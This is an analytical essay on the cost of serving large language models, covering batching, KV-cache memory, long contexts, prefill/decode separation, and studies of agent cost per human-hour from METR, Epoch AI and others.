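At each decode step, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 reads 500 gigabytes of weights and generates one token for each user in the batch. Increasing the batch from one user to 100 therefore reduces the weights read per token from 500 gigabytes to 5.

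In Epoch AI's example of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, reading the weights takes 869 milliseconds for the whole batch. Each request adds 0.5 milliseconds of cache reading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, two-thirds of it for prefill. The chips can do both at once, because they can start on the next batch's prompts while decode is waiting for memory (chunked prefill). A batch of B requests therefore takes

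time = max(869 + 0.5 × B, 1.5 × B) milliseconds

SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* estimates that a GB200 chip costs $2.21 an hour to own and run. The cost column in the table uses this estimate and includes the cost of processing the input.

| Users | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack | Cost per million output tokens |
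|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | $38 |
| 10 | 1,140 | 11,400 | $3.90 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | $0.41 |
| 869 | 767 | 667,000 | $0.07 |
| 2,000 | 333 | 667,000 | $0.07 |

Going from one user to 869 multiplies the rack's output by 580, while each user's tokens arrive only a third more slowly. Beyond 869 users the chips have no spare arithmetic, so a larger batch makes everyone wait longer and saves nothing. (Epoch also gives a lower figure for decode arithmetic, which would move this point to about 1,090 users.)

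When Epoch fitted its model to benchmark runs, it found that chips reach only about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and that every decode step adds a delay of about 5 milliseconds. These corrections lower the rack's output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second in the full version of the model, which includes speculative decoding. The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the largest benchmark runs used much less than a full rack. With the measured efficiencies in the formula above, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 4,500 users instead of 869.

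The figure for one user also needs correcting. K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. For one user, the chips read about 16 gigabytes of weights per step instead of 500. More users' tokens use more of the experts, and by about 100 users the chips read nearly all of them. This correction alone would reduce the gain from 580-fold to about 20-fold. But the 5-millisecond delay limits a single user to 200 steps per second, and users in a batch share that delay, so the real gain is probably still in the hundreds.

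At 400,000 tokens per second, a million output tokens cost the provider about 11 cents in chip time. Moonshot AI charges $4 for them, but Epoch guesses that it sells K2.6 close to cost. The difference may be because Moonshot uses slower chips, leaves some of them idle, or serves much longer prompts. With 128,000 tokens of fresh input, Epoch estimates 40 times fewer output tokens per second, which would raise the cost to about $4.40.

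### Why long contexts weaken the saving

Each user has a separate KV cache, so at each step the rack reads the weights once for a batch of 100 users but must read 100 caches. The table shows how much data the rack reads per output token, at 35 kilobytes of cache per token of context.

| Context in tokens | 1 user | 100 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 500 GB | 5.3 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 128,000 | 505 GB | 9.5 GB | 5.0 GB |
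| 256,000 | 509 GB | 14 GB | 9.5 GB |

Making the context 32 times as long adds only 2% to the data for a single user but multiplies it by 12 for 1,000 users. Sharing the weights makes every token cheaper, but it makes long contexts much more expensive relative to short ones.

K2.6 reads as much cache as weights when it serves about 1,800 users with 8,000 tokens each, or about 110 users with 128,000 tokens each. Beyond that point, most of the memory traffic comes from reading each user's own cache, so adding users saves little. With a smaller cache, it takes more users to reach that point. If K2.6 needed only 0.9 kilobytes per token, like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it would take about 4,300 users with 128,000 tokens each.

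Prefill for a long, uncached prompt takes more arithmetic per request, which also limits batch size. At 25,000 input tokens, the largest useful batch in Epoch's uncorrected model falls from 869 to 130. For agents with a cached history, memory is the main constraint.

Real agents often have contexts this long. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark based on 393 Claude Code sessions by SemiAnalysis staff. The benchmark replaces the text but keeps the timing and length of each request and the pattern of reuse. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. However, these sessions come from heavy users at one company. A rival benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis has a mean length of only about 27,000 tokens, according to NVIDIA.

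Long contexts can also slow down other users' requests in the same batch. In one test on GB300 chips, a decode step for requests of mixed lengths took 9.8 milliseconds longer than in the comparison run. Attention accounted for 8.4 milliseconds of that, because the short requests had to wait for the longest ones.

### Shared instructions

Requests from many users of the same product start with identical instructions and tool descriptions, so the provider can run prefill on that text once and keep one copy of its cache. With K2.6, sharing 10,000 tokens saves 0.35 gigabytes of cache for each additional user.

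Those 10,000 tokens make up most of a 12,000-token context but only 5% of a 200,000-token one, so sharing them usually reduces the cost of short contexts by a larger fraction. Subagents that all start from the same long text are an exception.

AgentX excludes this saving by putting a unique marker at the start of each replayed session, which stops sessions from reusing each other's caches. The benchmark's high cache-hit rates therefore come from agents rereading their own histories.

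### Speculative decoding

Batching spreads the weight reads over many users but doesn't reduce each user's cache reads. Speculative decoding spreads each cache read over several guessed tokens, which makes it particularly useful for long contexts. By Epoch's formulas, reading K2.6's cache at 128,000 tokens takes nearly three times as long as the decode arithmetic, so the chips can check almost three tokens per read before arithmetic becomes the limit.

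Speculative decoding gains nothing when contexts are short and the batch is full, because the chips have little spare computing capacity for checking guessed tokens. It also does little for someone who pastes in a long document and wants a short answer, since most of that work is prefill.

It benefits a single user too, so it is not strictly an economy of scale. It also replaces some of the benefit of batching, because the chips reach their arithmetic limit at a smaller batch size.

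The gain depends on how many guesses the large model accepts. AgentX's replacement text could have made the guesses unusually good or bad, so Quilici and colleagues measured how many it accepts on real coding work and used that number in the benchmark.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs fast memory, so a provider with enough chips can run them on separate groups of chips and send the finished cache from the prefill group to the decode group. Long prompts then no longer delay the tokens that other users are waiting for.

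SemiAnalysis found that this can matter more than chip speed. In theory, a GB300 should produce at most 1.25 times as many tokens per dollar as a GB200. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis measured an advantage of 2.31 times, because the GB300's larger memory made room for a wider arrangement of prefill and decode chips that a GB200 rack couldn't hold. Providers would gain less with settings other than the one that produced this best result.

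Requests with a lot of new text benefit most. An agent that adds only a tool result to a long cached history has little prefill to move elsewhere. The transfer between the groups also gets harder as contexts grow, because the cache gets larger. K2.6's cache for 128,000 tokens is 4.5 gigabytes. On MiniMax-M3, the slowest 1% of transfers took at least 26.7 seconds until Nvidia's engineers combined thousands of small pieces into larger ones, which reduced that minimum to about an eighth of a second.

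Errors in these transfers can also make the answers less accurate, which a benchmark that measures only speed would miss. In a test with a shared opening of 127,500 tokens, one system put parts of the cache in the wrong place, and the model found only 2 of 128 hidden facts. After a fix, it found all 128.

### Caches in ordinary memory and flash

High-bandwidth memory is expensive and fills up quickly when contexts are long. Providers can move the caches of waiting agents to the server's ordinary memory and load them back for the next call.

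AgentX shows when this becomes necessary. When Nvidia's B300 chips ran 384 sessions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at once, 91% of the input was already cached in the chips' own memory and another 1.4% in ordinary memory. On the older B200 chips, with 196 sessions, only 73% was cached in the chips' own memory and nearly 20% in ordinary memory. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but had about twice as much room for caches, presumably because the model's weights take up the same amount on both.

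Loading a cache is much faster than recomputing it. In a test on AMD's software, reloading 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took about 2.5 seconds. Loading time grows in proportion to context length, but recomputation time with full attention grows faster, so reloading saves more time on longer contexts. For a short prompt, the transfer may not be worthwhile. When DeepSeek-V4's caches no longer fit on the chips, moving them to ordinary memory gave 82% more output than recomputing them.

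Ordinary memory works best when it can hold 1.5 to 3 times as much cache as the chips can. On Nvidia's older H200 chips, relying on it for many users at once caused delays that Quilici and colleagues call unreasonable. Flash storage could hold far more and should suit agents that take long pauses, but the first version of AgentX doesn't test it.

### More customers, fewer idle chips

A provider has to own enough chips for its busiest moments. Suppose each agent has a request in progress half the time, independently of the others. With 100 agents, the average is 50 requests at once, but the provider needs capacity for about 60, 20% above the average, to handle them all 98% of the time. With 10,000 agents, the average is 5,000 and it needs capacity for about 5,100, only 2% above the average.

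Long contexts make demand on each rack less steady. A GB200 rack can hold the caches of about 46,000 contexts of 8,000 tokens each, but only about 2,900 contexts of 128,000 tokens. With a sixteenth as many users, random swings in demand are about four times as large relative to the average. Long-context work therefore gains more from pooling many racks, but moving a session to a less busy rack requires transferring its cache or computing it again.

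Pooling can't smooth out the rise in demand during working hours, when most customers are active at the same time. Long tasks may help, because someone who leaves an agent running overnight doesn't need each token quickly, so the provider can put the task in a larger batch or run it when chips would otherwise be idle. Quilici and colleagues mention very long-running agents as a use for settings that produce the most tokens but respond slowly.

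Larger systems also have drawbacks. If each group of chips keeps its own caches, the system must send every call to the group that has the right history. In one MiniMax-M3 setup with 32 sessions, only 28.8% of the input came from a cache, when 96% could have. A 300,000-token session that reached the wrong group had to be processed from the beginning. Smaller servers performed better per dollar than full racks on this model, partly because the software that directs requests became a bottleneck.

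### Economies of scale and better technology

Tokens get cheaper through economies of scale when a provider serves more users with the same chips, software and model, whereas better technology lowers the cost even if the number of users stays the same. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch's estimate that the price of a fixed level of capability falls about 13-fold a year. Batching can't explain this steady fall, because its gain largely stops once each rack has a full batch, and a large provider can already fill its racks.

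Software fixes can produce very large gains on the same chips. AMD's system at first discarded most of the stored caches it found for DeepSeek-V4 because they lacked the most recent tokens, which the model's sliding window needs. Keeping those tokens raised the share of input served from the cache from 5.6% to 96.5% in a test with 48 sessions.

Newer chips have improved more at running agents than at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents uses Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

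The index assumes 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. On this workload, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, made up 73% of the world's capacity for running agents in mid-2026 but half of its peak arithmetic capacity.

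Epoch's 90% range for the growth is 4.2- to 5.1-fold, but that range covers only uncertainty about which chips companies have bought. When Epoch checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300's measured output was about half the predicted figure. If the index overestimates newer chips more than older ones, real capacity has grown less than 4.6-fold.

Nvidia claims that a GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. It also claims that the rack costs up to 1.5 times less per token than a GB200 rack on requests with 128,000 input and 8,000 output tokens, according to DataCenterNews US. Both figures are best cases, and they use different baseline chips and different units.

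The next step will probably be smaller. Epoch expects Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to have 2.2 times the GB300's capacity for agents. Better chips lower the relative cost of long contexts, but a provider of any size can get most of that benefit by renting them.

### Demand can raise prices while costs fall

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold each year.

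Capacity for long-context requests would run short first. Epoch estimated that if all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. At the shorter length, supply would be at least five times demand, and growth at these rates would use up a five-fold surplus in about a year and a half. At the longer length, supply could already be as little as an eighth of demand.

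Epoch calls these demand figures highly uncertain. The 10-fold growth estimate comes from token counts at Google and across the industry, which mix small models with large ones. Price cuts may also have caused some of the growth. The supply estimate for 128,000 tokens leaves out caching.

Later figures are mixed. Capacity for running agents grew faster than 3.4-fold over the year to mid-2026, but Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling about every month. These researchers are an unusual group of users, and such growth can't last long, but it shows how quickly demand can rise when agents become more useful.

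Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions with efficient open models. The lower figure is roughly one agent for each of the world's 30 million software engineers, which would be too few if a single task used hundreds of subagents.

If demand outgrows supply, Epoch expects the price of tokens from large models to rise while everyday users move to smaller ones. Prices could rise even while the provider's cost per token falls, because customers would be bidding for a limited number of chips. There was no such rise in list prices by late 2026, when Anthropic charged less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. But providers can ration use without raising prices, and Anthropic has reduced its quotas at peak hours.

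A shortage of memory would probably affect long tasks most. One 128,000-token context takes as much memory as sixteen 8,000-token ones, so a provider with no spare memory gives up sixteen of the shorter requests for each long one it accepts.

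## What measurements show about cost per human-hour

Long contexts and failed attempts raise the cost per human-hour of long tasks, while more efficient attention, context resets and large batches lower it. Only measurements can establish the net effect. Most existing measurements concern programming, and several rely on METR's tasks.

### One model on tasks of different lengths

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source programs, each with an expert estimate of how long a professional developer would need to fix it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on all 500. Each model tried each bug four times, and the agents kept their whole history in context.

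Faults that take people longer tended to use more tokens, but the link was weak. Bai and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means that two rankings agree on every pair of items and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. At 0.32, the fault with the longer time estimate used more tokens in roughly two-thirds of pairs. About 11% of the faults estimated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average fault estimated at under 15 minutes. Per human-hour, they used less than a quarter as many tokens as that average short fault.

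These results don't yield a reliable cost exponent. Only three faults have estimates above four hours, so the data stop before the effects of very long tasks would appear. The estimates are also rough, and random errors in them lower the measured exponent because some faults labelled as long are really short.

Two attempts by the same model to fix the same fault can cost very different amounts. On average, the most expensive of four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the largest gap was 30-fold in tokens. Accuracy rose only slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files, so some of the extra money probably paid for repeated work.

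Models tended to use more tokens when they failed than when they succeeded. All eight models solved the same 230 faults, and all eight failed on another 100. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used up to half a million more tokens per fault on the unsolved group than on the solved group, and Kimi K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring because they can't detect when a task is beyond their ability.

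This makes long tasks more expensive than the simple formula for expected cost per success implies, because that formula assumes that a failure costs the same as a success. If a failure costs f times as much, a customer who retries until the agent succeeds spends on average

cost of a successful attempt × (1 + f × (1 − p) / p)

where p is the chance of success. With f = 1.5, a success costs 2.5 times as much as a single successful attempt when p is 50%, and seven times as much when p is 20%. With f = 1, the multiples would be two and five. (The 100 unsolved faults may simply have been harder, so f could be lower for repeated attempts at one task.)

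Bai and colleagues also found that input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a more even split for five programming tasks at Kimi K3's list prices. The effort setting in the table controls how much the model reasons.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens, low effort | Share of bill, low effort | Share of tokens, maximum effort | Share of bill, maximum effort |
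|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6.6% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% | 94.4% | 37.6% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% | 2.5% | 50.0% |

Cached input made up at least nine-tenths of the tokens but only about a third of the bill, because Kimi K3's cache discount is large. Output made up half the bill. The cost of rereading cached input grows faster than the cost of output, so it should be a larger share of the bill on tasks with hundreds of calls. An exponent measured on short repairs like these would therefore probably be too low for long projects.

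METR's tasks include much longer ones, and the token counts it publishes for most attempts can be multiplied by list prices to estimate costs. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks that take humans one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, or about 90 cents per human-hour for a 90-minute task. Among successful attempts by various models, the AI's cost as a share of the human's doesn't rise with task length and tends to fall.

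Successes are a biased sample, which may be why the cost exponent appears to be below 1 here. Suppose an agent tries ten eight-hour tasks. It solves two that need $10 of work each and fails at the other eight, which would need $100 each. The successes then cost $1.25 per human-hour, while solving all ten would cost an average of $10.25 per human-hour. As tasks get longer, the agent solves a smaller share of them, and the ones it solves are more likely to be unusually cheap.

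### A bigger budget for the same model

Cost per human-hour rises much faster in an analysis that holds the model fixed and raises its budget. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 included a chart of the time horizon each model reaches at each level of spending per task. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimates from this chart that GPT-5 costs $13 per human-hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 at two hours. The human engineers on the same chart cost at least $120 per hour.

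Those rates imply budgets of about $10 and $240 per task. The budget grows 25-fold while the horizon grows 2.7-fold, so the budget scales with the horizon raised to a power of about 3.3. Doubling GPT-5's horizon would therefore take about ten times as much money. Ord found similar patterns for other models. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 per human-hour at its cheapest and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and xAI's Grok 4 went from 40 cents to $13.

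These figures depend on how METR drew the chart. It ran each model once with a large budget. To find the horizon at a smaller budget, it counted every attempt unfinished within that budget as a failure and refitted the success curve. Each budget on the chart is therefore the most an agent may spend on any one task, which can be far more than it spends on a typical one.

Dividing this cap by the horizon can give a cost per human-hour that doesn't match any task. Suppose an agent spends $5 per human-hour on every task. With a cap of $10, it can finish tasks of up to two hours, and its fitted horizon is an hour and a half. A cap of $40 also lets it finish some eight-hour tasks, and those successes raise its fitted horizon to two hours. At the $40 cap, Ord's method gives $20 per human-hour. Between the two caps, it gives an exponent of almost 5, although the true exponent is 1.

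Something like this happened with GPT-5. Once the cap exceeded $10, successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours accounted for most of the rise in its horizon. Across the models in METR's data, the cap needed to reach nearly the full horizon, divided by that horizon, is $5 to $59 per human-hour. That is 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful attempts at tasks about as long as the horizon. Because this ratio differs so much between models, it can also create or hide a trend across them.

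The median cost of a successful attempt, on the other hand, understates what a customer pays, because it leaves out failed attempts, which may run until they reach the cap. The average cost of GPT-5's attempts is therefore probably between Ord's figures and the $1.29, and much nearer the lower end if most failures stop early.

METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive earlier model. Ord warns that the true costs could be several times lower. That would reduce GPT-5's hourly rates at 45 minutes and two hours by the same factor, leaving the exponent at 3.3. The caps are a more serious problem for the exponent.

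A larger token budget helps much more on some kinds of task than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts they were told whether each answer was right. When a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the older part. A separate model ended any attempt that kept producing the same answer.

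| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Enlarged budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

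On the two programming tests, models achieved nearly all the available gains within the usual budgets. The results for mathematics and expert knowledge are less certain than the averages suggest, because the gain varied a lot between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

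Raising the budget tenfold doesn't necessarily raise spending tenfold, because many attempts end early. When models had feedback on whether their answers were right, only 5% of FrontierMath attempts used the whole budget. About 65% ended early with a correct answer, and the other 30% ended because the model kept repeating itself. If every attempt had spent ten times as much and the success rate had risen from 50% to 62%, the cost per success would have risen about eightfold. The actual increase must have been smaller, but McFadyen and colleagues measured spending in tokens and didn't convert it to dollars.

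They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance that at least one attempt was right rose from 42% with one attempt to 61% with ten. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did slightly worse when the budget was split. A model can answer an exam question after little work, but an attempt at a FrontierMath problem or a large programming task can end before the model makes any progress. A developer can therefore keep contexts short by making many small attempts at some tasks, but for others one long attempt works as well or better.

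None of these tests includes human completion times, so the results can't show cost per human-hour. They do show that the return on extra spending varies too much between domains for a single exponent to describe.

### Agents and people improving the same program

METR's expenditure horizon compares the two kinds of spending in dollars. In July 2026, METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The record was already about 86 seconds when METR's agents started, so further progress required small improvements to a program that people had worked on for a long time.

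METR interviewed two frequent contributors and concluded that a 1% speedup takes a person roughly 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, and METR used about $2,500. It then ran six agents with large budgets. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in the measurements, which METR discovered by retesting their final programs. METR put the models' expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000.

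An agent at its expenditure horizon costs the same per unit of progress as a person. At $150 per human-hour, an agent that reaches this point after spending $3,000 has done what a person would do in 20 hours. If it then spent another $7,000 without further progress, its cost would rise to $500 per human-hour.

These dollar figures include the cost of running experiments as well as the model's tokens. The agents had constant access to four servers with Nvidia H100 chips, and experiments on them accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would be much cheaper but wouldn't change the expenditure horizon dramatically, because the agents stopped finding improvements.

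The human figures are also uncertain because they rest on the two interviews and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past contributions. METR doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on this contest. Optimisation also differs from most long tasks because each new speedup is harder to find than the last, whereas the eighth hour of writing a program needn't be harder than the first.

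### Successive models at their own time horizons

Ord was mainly interested in how the cost per human-hour changes from one frontier model to the next, when each works on tasks at its own 50% time horizon. If horizons and the cost of a task at the horizon both triple each year, the cost per human-hour stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, METR's trend would show what is possible at any price, and affordable agents would fall further behind it.

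METR's total spending on each model couldn't answer this, because it is sometimes just enough for performance to level off and sometimes many times more. Ord therefore picked two points on each model's curve of horizon against budget:

- The sweet spot is the point with the lowest cost per human-hour. Up to there, the horizon grows faster than the budget. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly.
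- The saturation point is where the curve has become so flat that a 10% larger budget extends the horizon by only 1%. Ord calls the choice of 10% somewhat arbitrary.

At the sweet spot, costs ranged from 40 cents per human-hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both points, although the correlation at the sweet spot was weak. Ord concluded that the data provide moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, practical uses of agents will fall further and further behind METR's headline figures.

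He also listed reasons for caution. The chart covers few models, and he read the points off by eye without fitting a trend or plotting costs against release dates. Some curves turn upwards at the end because the models waited until the last moment to answer, so it is hard to tell where they level off. The estimated OpenAI prices matter more here than they did for GPT-5 alone, because o3 and GPT-5 make hourly costs seem to rise, and lowering their prices would weaken the trend. On a later METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars, the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller, but models with longer horizons still used more tokens.

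### Larger tasks or more spending per unit of work

The cost of running a model can grow because its tasks are larger or because it spends more on the same amount of work. Only the second makes agents less competitive with people, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues for treating the two separately. Suppose one year's best model does tasks that take a person one hour for $3 each, and the next year's does 16-hour tasks for $48 each. The cost per task has risen 16-fold, but the model's cost per human-hour of work is still $3. If the 16-hour tasks cost $480 each instead, the cost per human-hour would also have risen, tenfold, to $30.

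METR's data on individual attempts suggest that most of the growth has been of the first kind. Successful attempts at tasks close to a model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and this share hasn't risen from one frontier model to the next. For a person who charges $120 an hour, that is $3.60 per human-hour. The pattern also holds at the 80% horizon, where models succeed at most tasks, so the result depends less on a few cheap ones.

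Counting failed attempts noticeably raises the share for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent a lot on failures. It changes the share little for most other models and doesn't produce an upward trend. If failures cost as much as successes, the expected cost per success at the 50% horizon is about 6% of the human's. A reviewer who needs a fifth of the time a person would take to do the task then costs more than the agent.

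Another way to test Ord's concern is to limit spending to a fraction of the human cost and measure the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within that limit. With no limit, this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. With a limit of a quarter, an eighth or even a thirty-second of the human cost, it has still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. A tight limit excludes some models, but enough others meet it that progress hardly slows.

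These calculations also have weaknesses. They assume half of the tokens were output, though this gave about the right cost for the few attempts where METR recorded the exact amount. METR also ran models with different agent programs, some of which use far more tokens than others. Such differences would have to change costs several-fold, and in step with the models' release dates, to hide a substantial rise. On balance, METR's data fit a roughly constant unit cost at the frontier better than Ord's exponential rise, because they use the cost of each attempt while his figures use the cap.

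Results on other benchmarks support Ord, however. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token counts from Epoch AI with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running the best available model on three fixed sets of questions: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), a set of mathematics competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified. That cost rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. The tasks didn't get longer, so the whole increase is of Greenblatt's second kind.

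Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen while tokens get cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a small gain in accuracy takes 100 times as much inference, the record-setting model costs ten times as much to run. Their trends are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

They also estimated how fast performance would have improved at a fixed cost, using the models with the best performance for their price. With cost held constant, progress was about half as fast on the science questions, about 80% as fast on SWE-bench Verified, and about 85% as fast on the mathematics problems. Higher spending therefore seems to have mattered much less for programming than for science questions, which could explain why the trend in METR's mostly programming tasks looks so different. But the SWE-bench estimate uses only 13 data points and is very uncertain.

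### The same task over time

Ord's comparison includes only models that were at the frontier when they were released. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the comparison therefore leaves out how quickly cheaper models catch up. Epoch estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

The cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, for example, fell about 3-fold in the eight months from April to December 2025, a rate of just over 5-fold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach that score in April, while GPT-5.2 needed only five million in December. The cost fell by less than the token count because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more.

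If costs keep falling this way, a high initial price will delay the use of agents but not prevent it. Suppose the first agent that can do a 200-hour project costs $50,000 to use, and a person charges $100 an hour, or $20,000 for the project. If the agent's cost falls 5-fold a year, it becomes cheaper than the person after about seven months. At 10-fold a year, it takes about five months.

Epoch AI thinks the decline could slow. Developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in varied real work. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent.

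Gundlach and colleagues measured the fall more systematically. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. The table shows their results for models that offered the best performance for their price.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4- to 11.5-fold |
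| Mathematics competition problems | 11.7-fold | 5.3- to 25.9-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | From a 47% rise to a 32-fold fall |

SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests agents. Its data are scarce, so its interval is wide enough to include no fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues also had no historical prices for cached tokens, a significant part of an agent's cost, so they used current ones. The evidence for falling prices is therefore weaker for long tasks than for single questions.

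Falling prices per token can also overstate how much customers save. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index adjusted for the capability of the models on sale. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year, so most of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. If the new models use more tokens for each task, however, customers save less than the index implies, or nothing.

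To allow for this, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it needed for a standard set of tests. The result depends on the period and on how the index combines the months:

| Period | Estimated annual change in the price per completed task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
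| March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Two of the estimates are rises and one is a fall, and every interval includes zero. The paper's first version, from August 2026, included a claim about the price per task, which Zhu withdrew in November. The main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. If a model's token use changed over those months, the index doesn't reflect it.

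Zhu's result is compatible with Epoch AI's later estimate that the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year. Epoch's estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, while Zhu's index covers a broad range of models. Only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options appear in Zhu's task data. A customer who always switches to the cheapest option could see prices fall quickly even if the average price per task hardly changed.

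These price trends track test scores rather than tasks of known lengths, so they don't show how cost changes with task length. But they suggest the cost exponent could change over time. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Prices may also fall faster for longer tasks, since these are usually harder for models. If the lowest cost of doing a one-hour task halved in a year and that of an eight-hour task fell tenfold, the exponent between them would fall by about 0.8. An exponent of 1.8 would drop to about 1, and the eight-hour task would then cost about the same per human-hour as the one-hour task.
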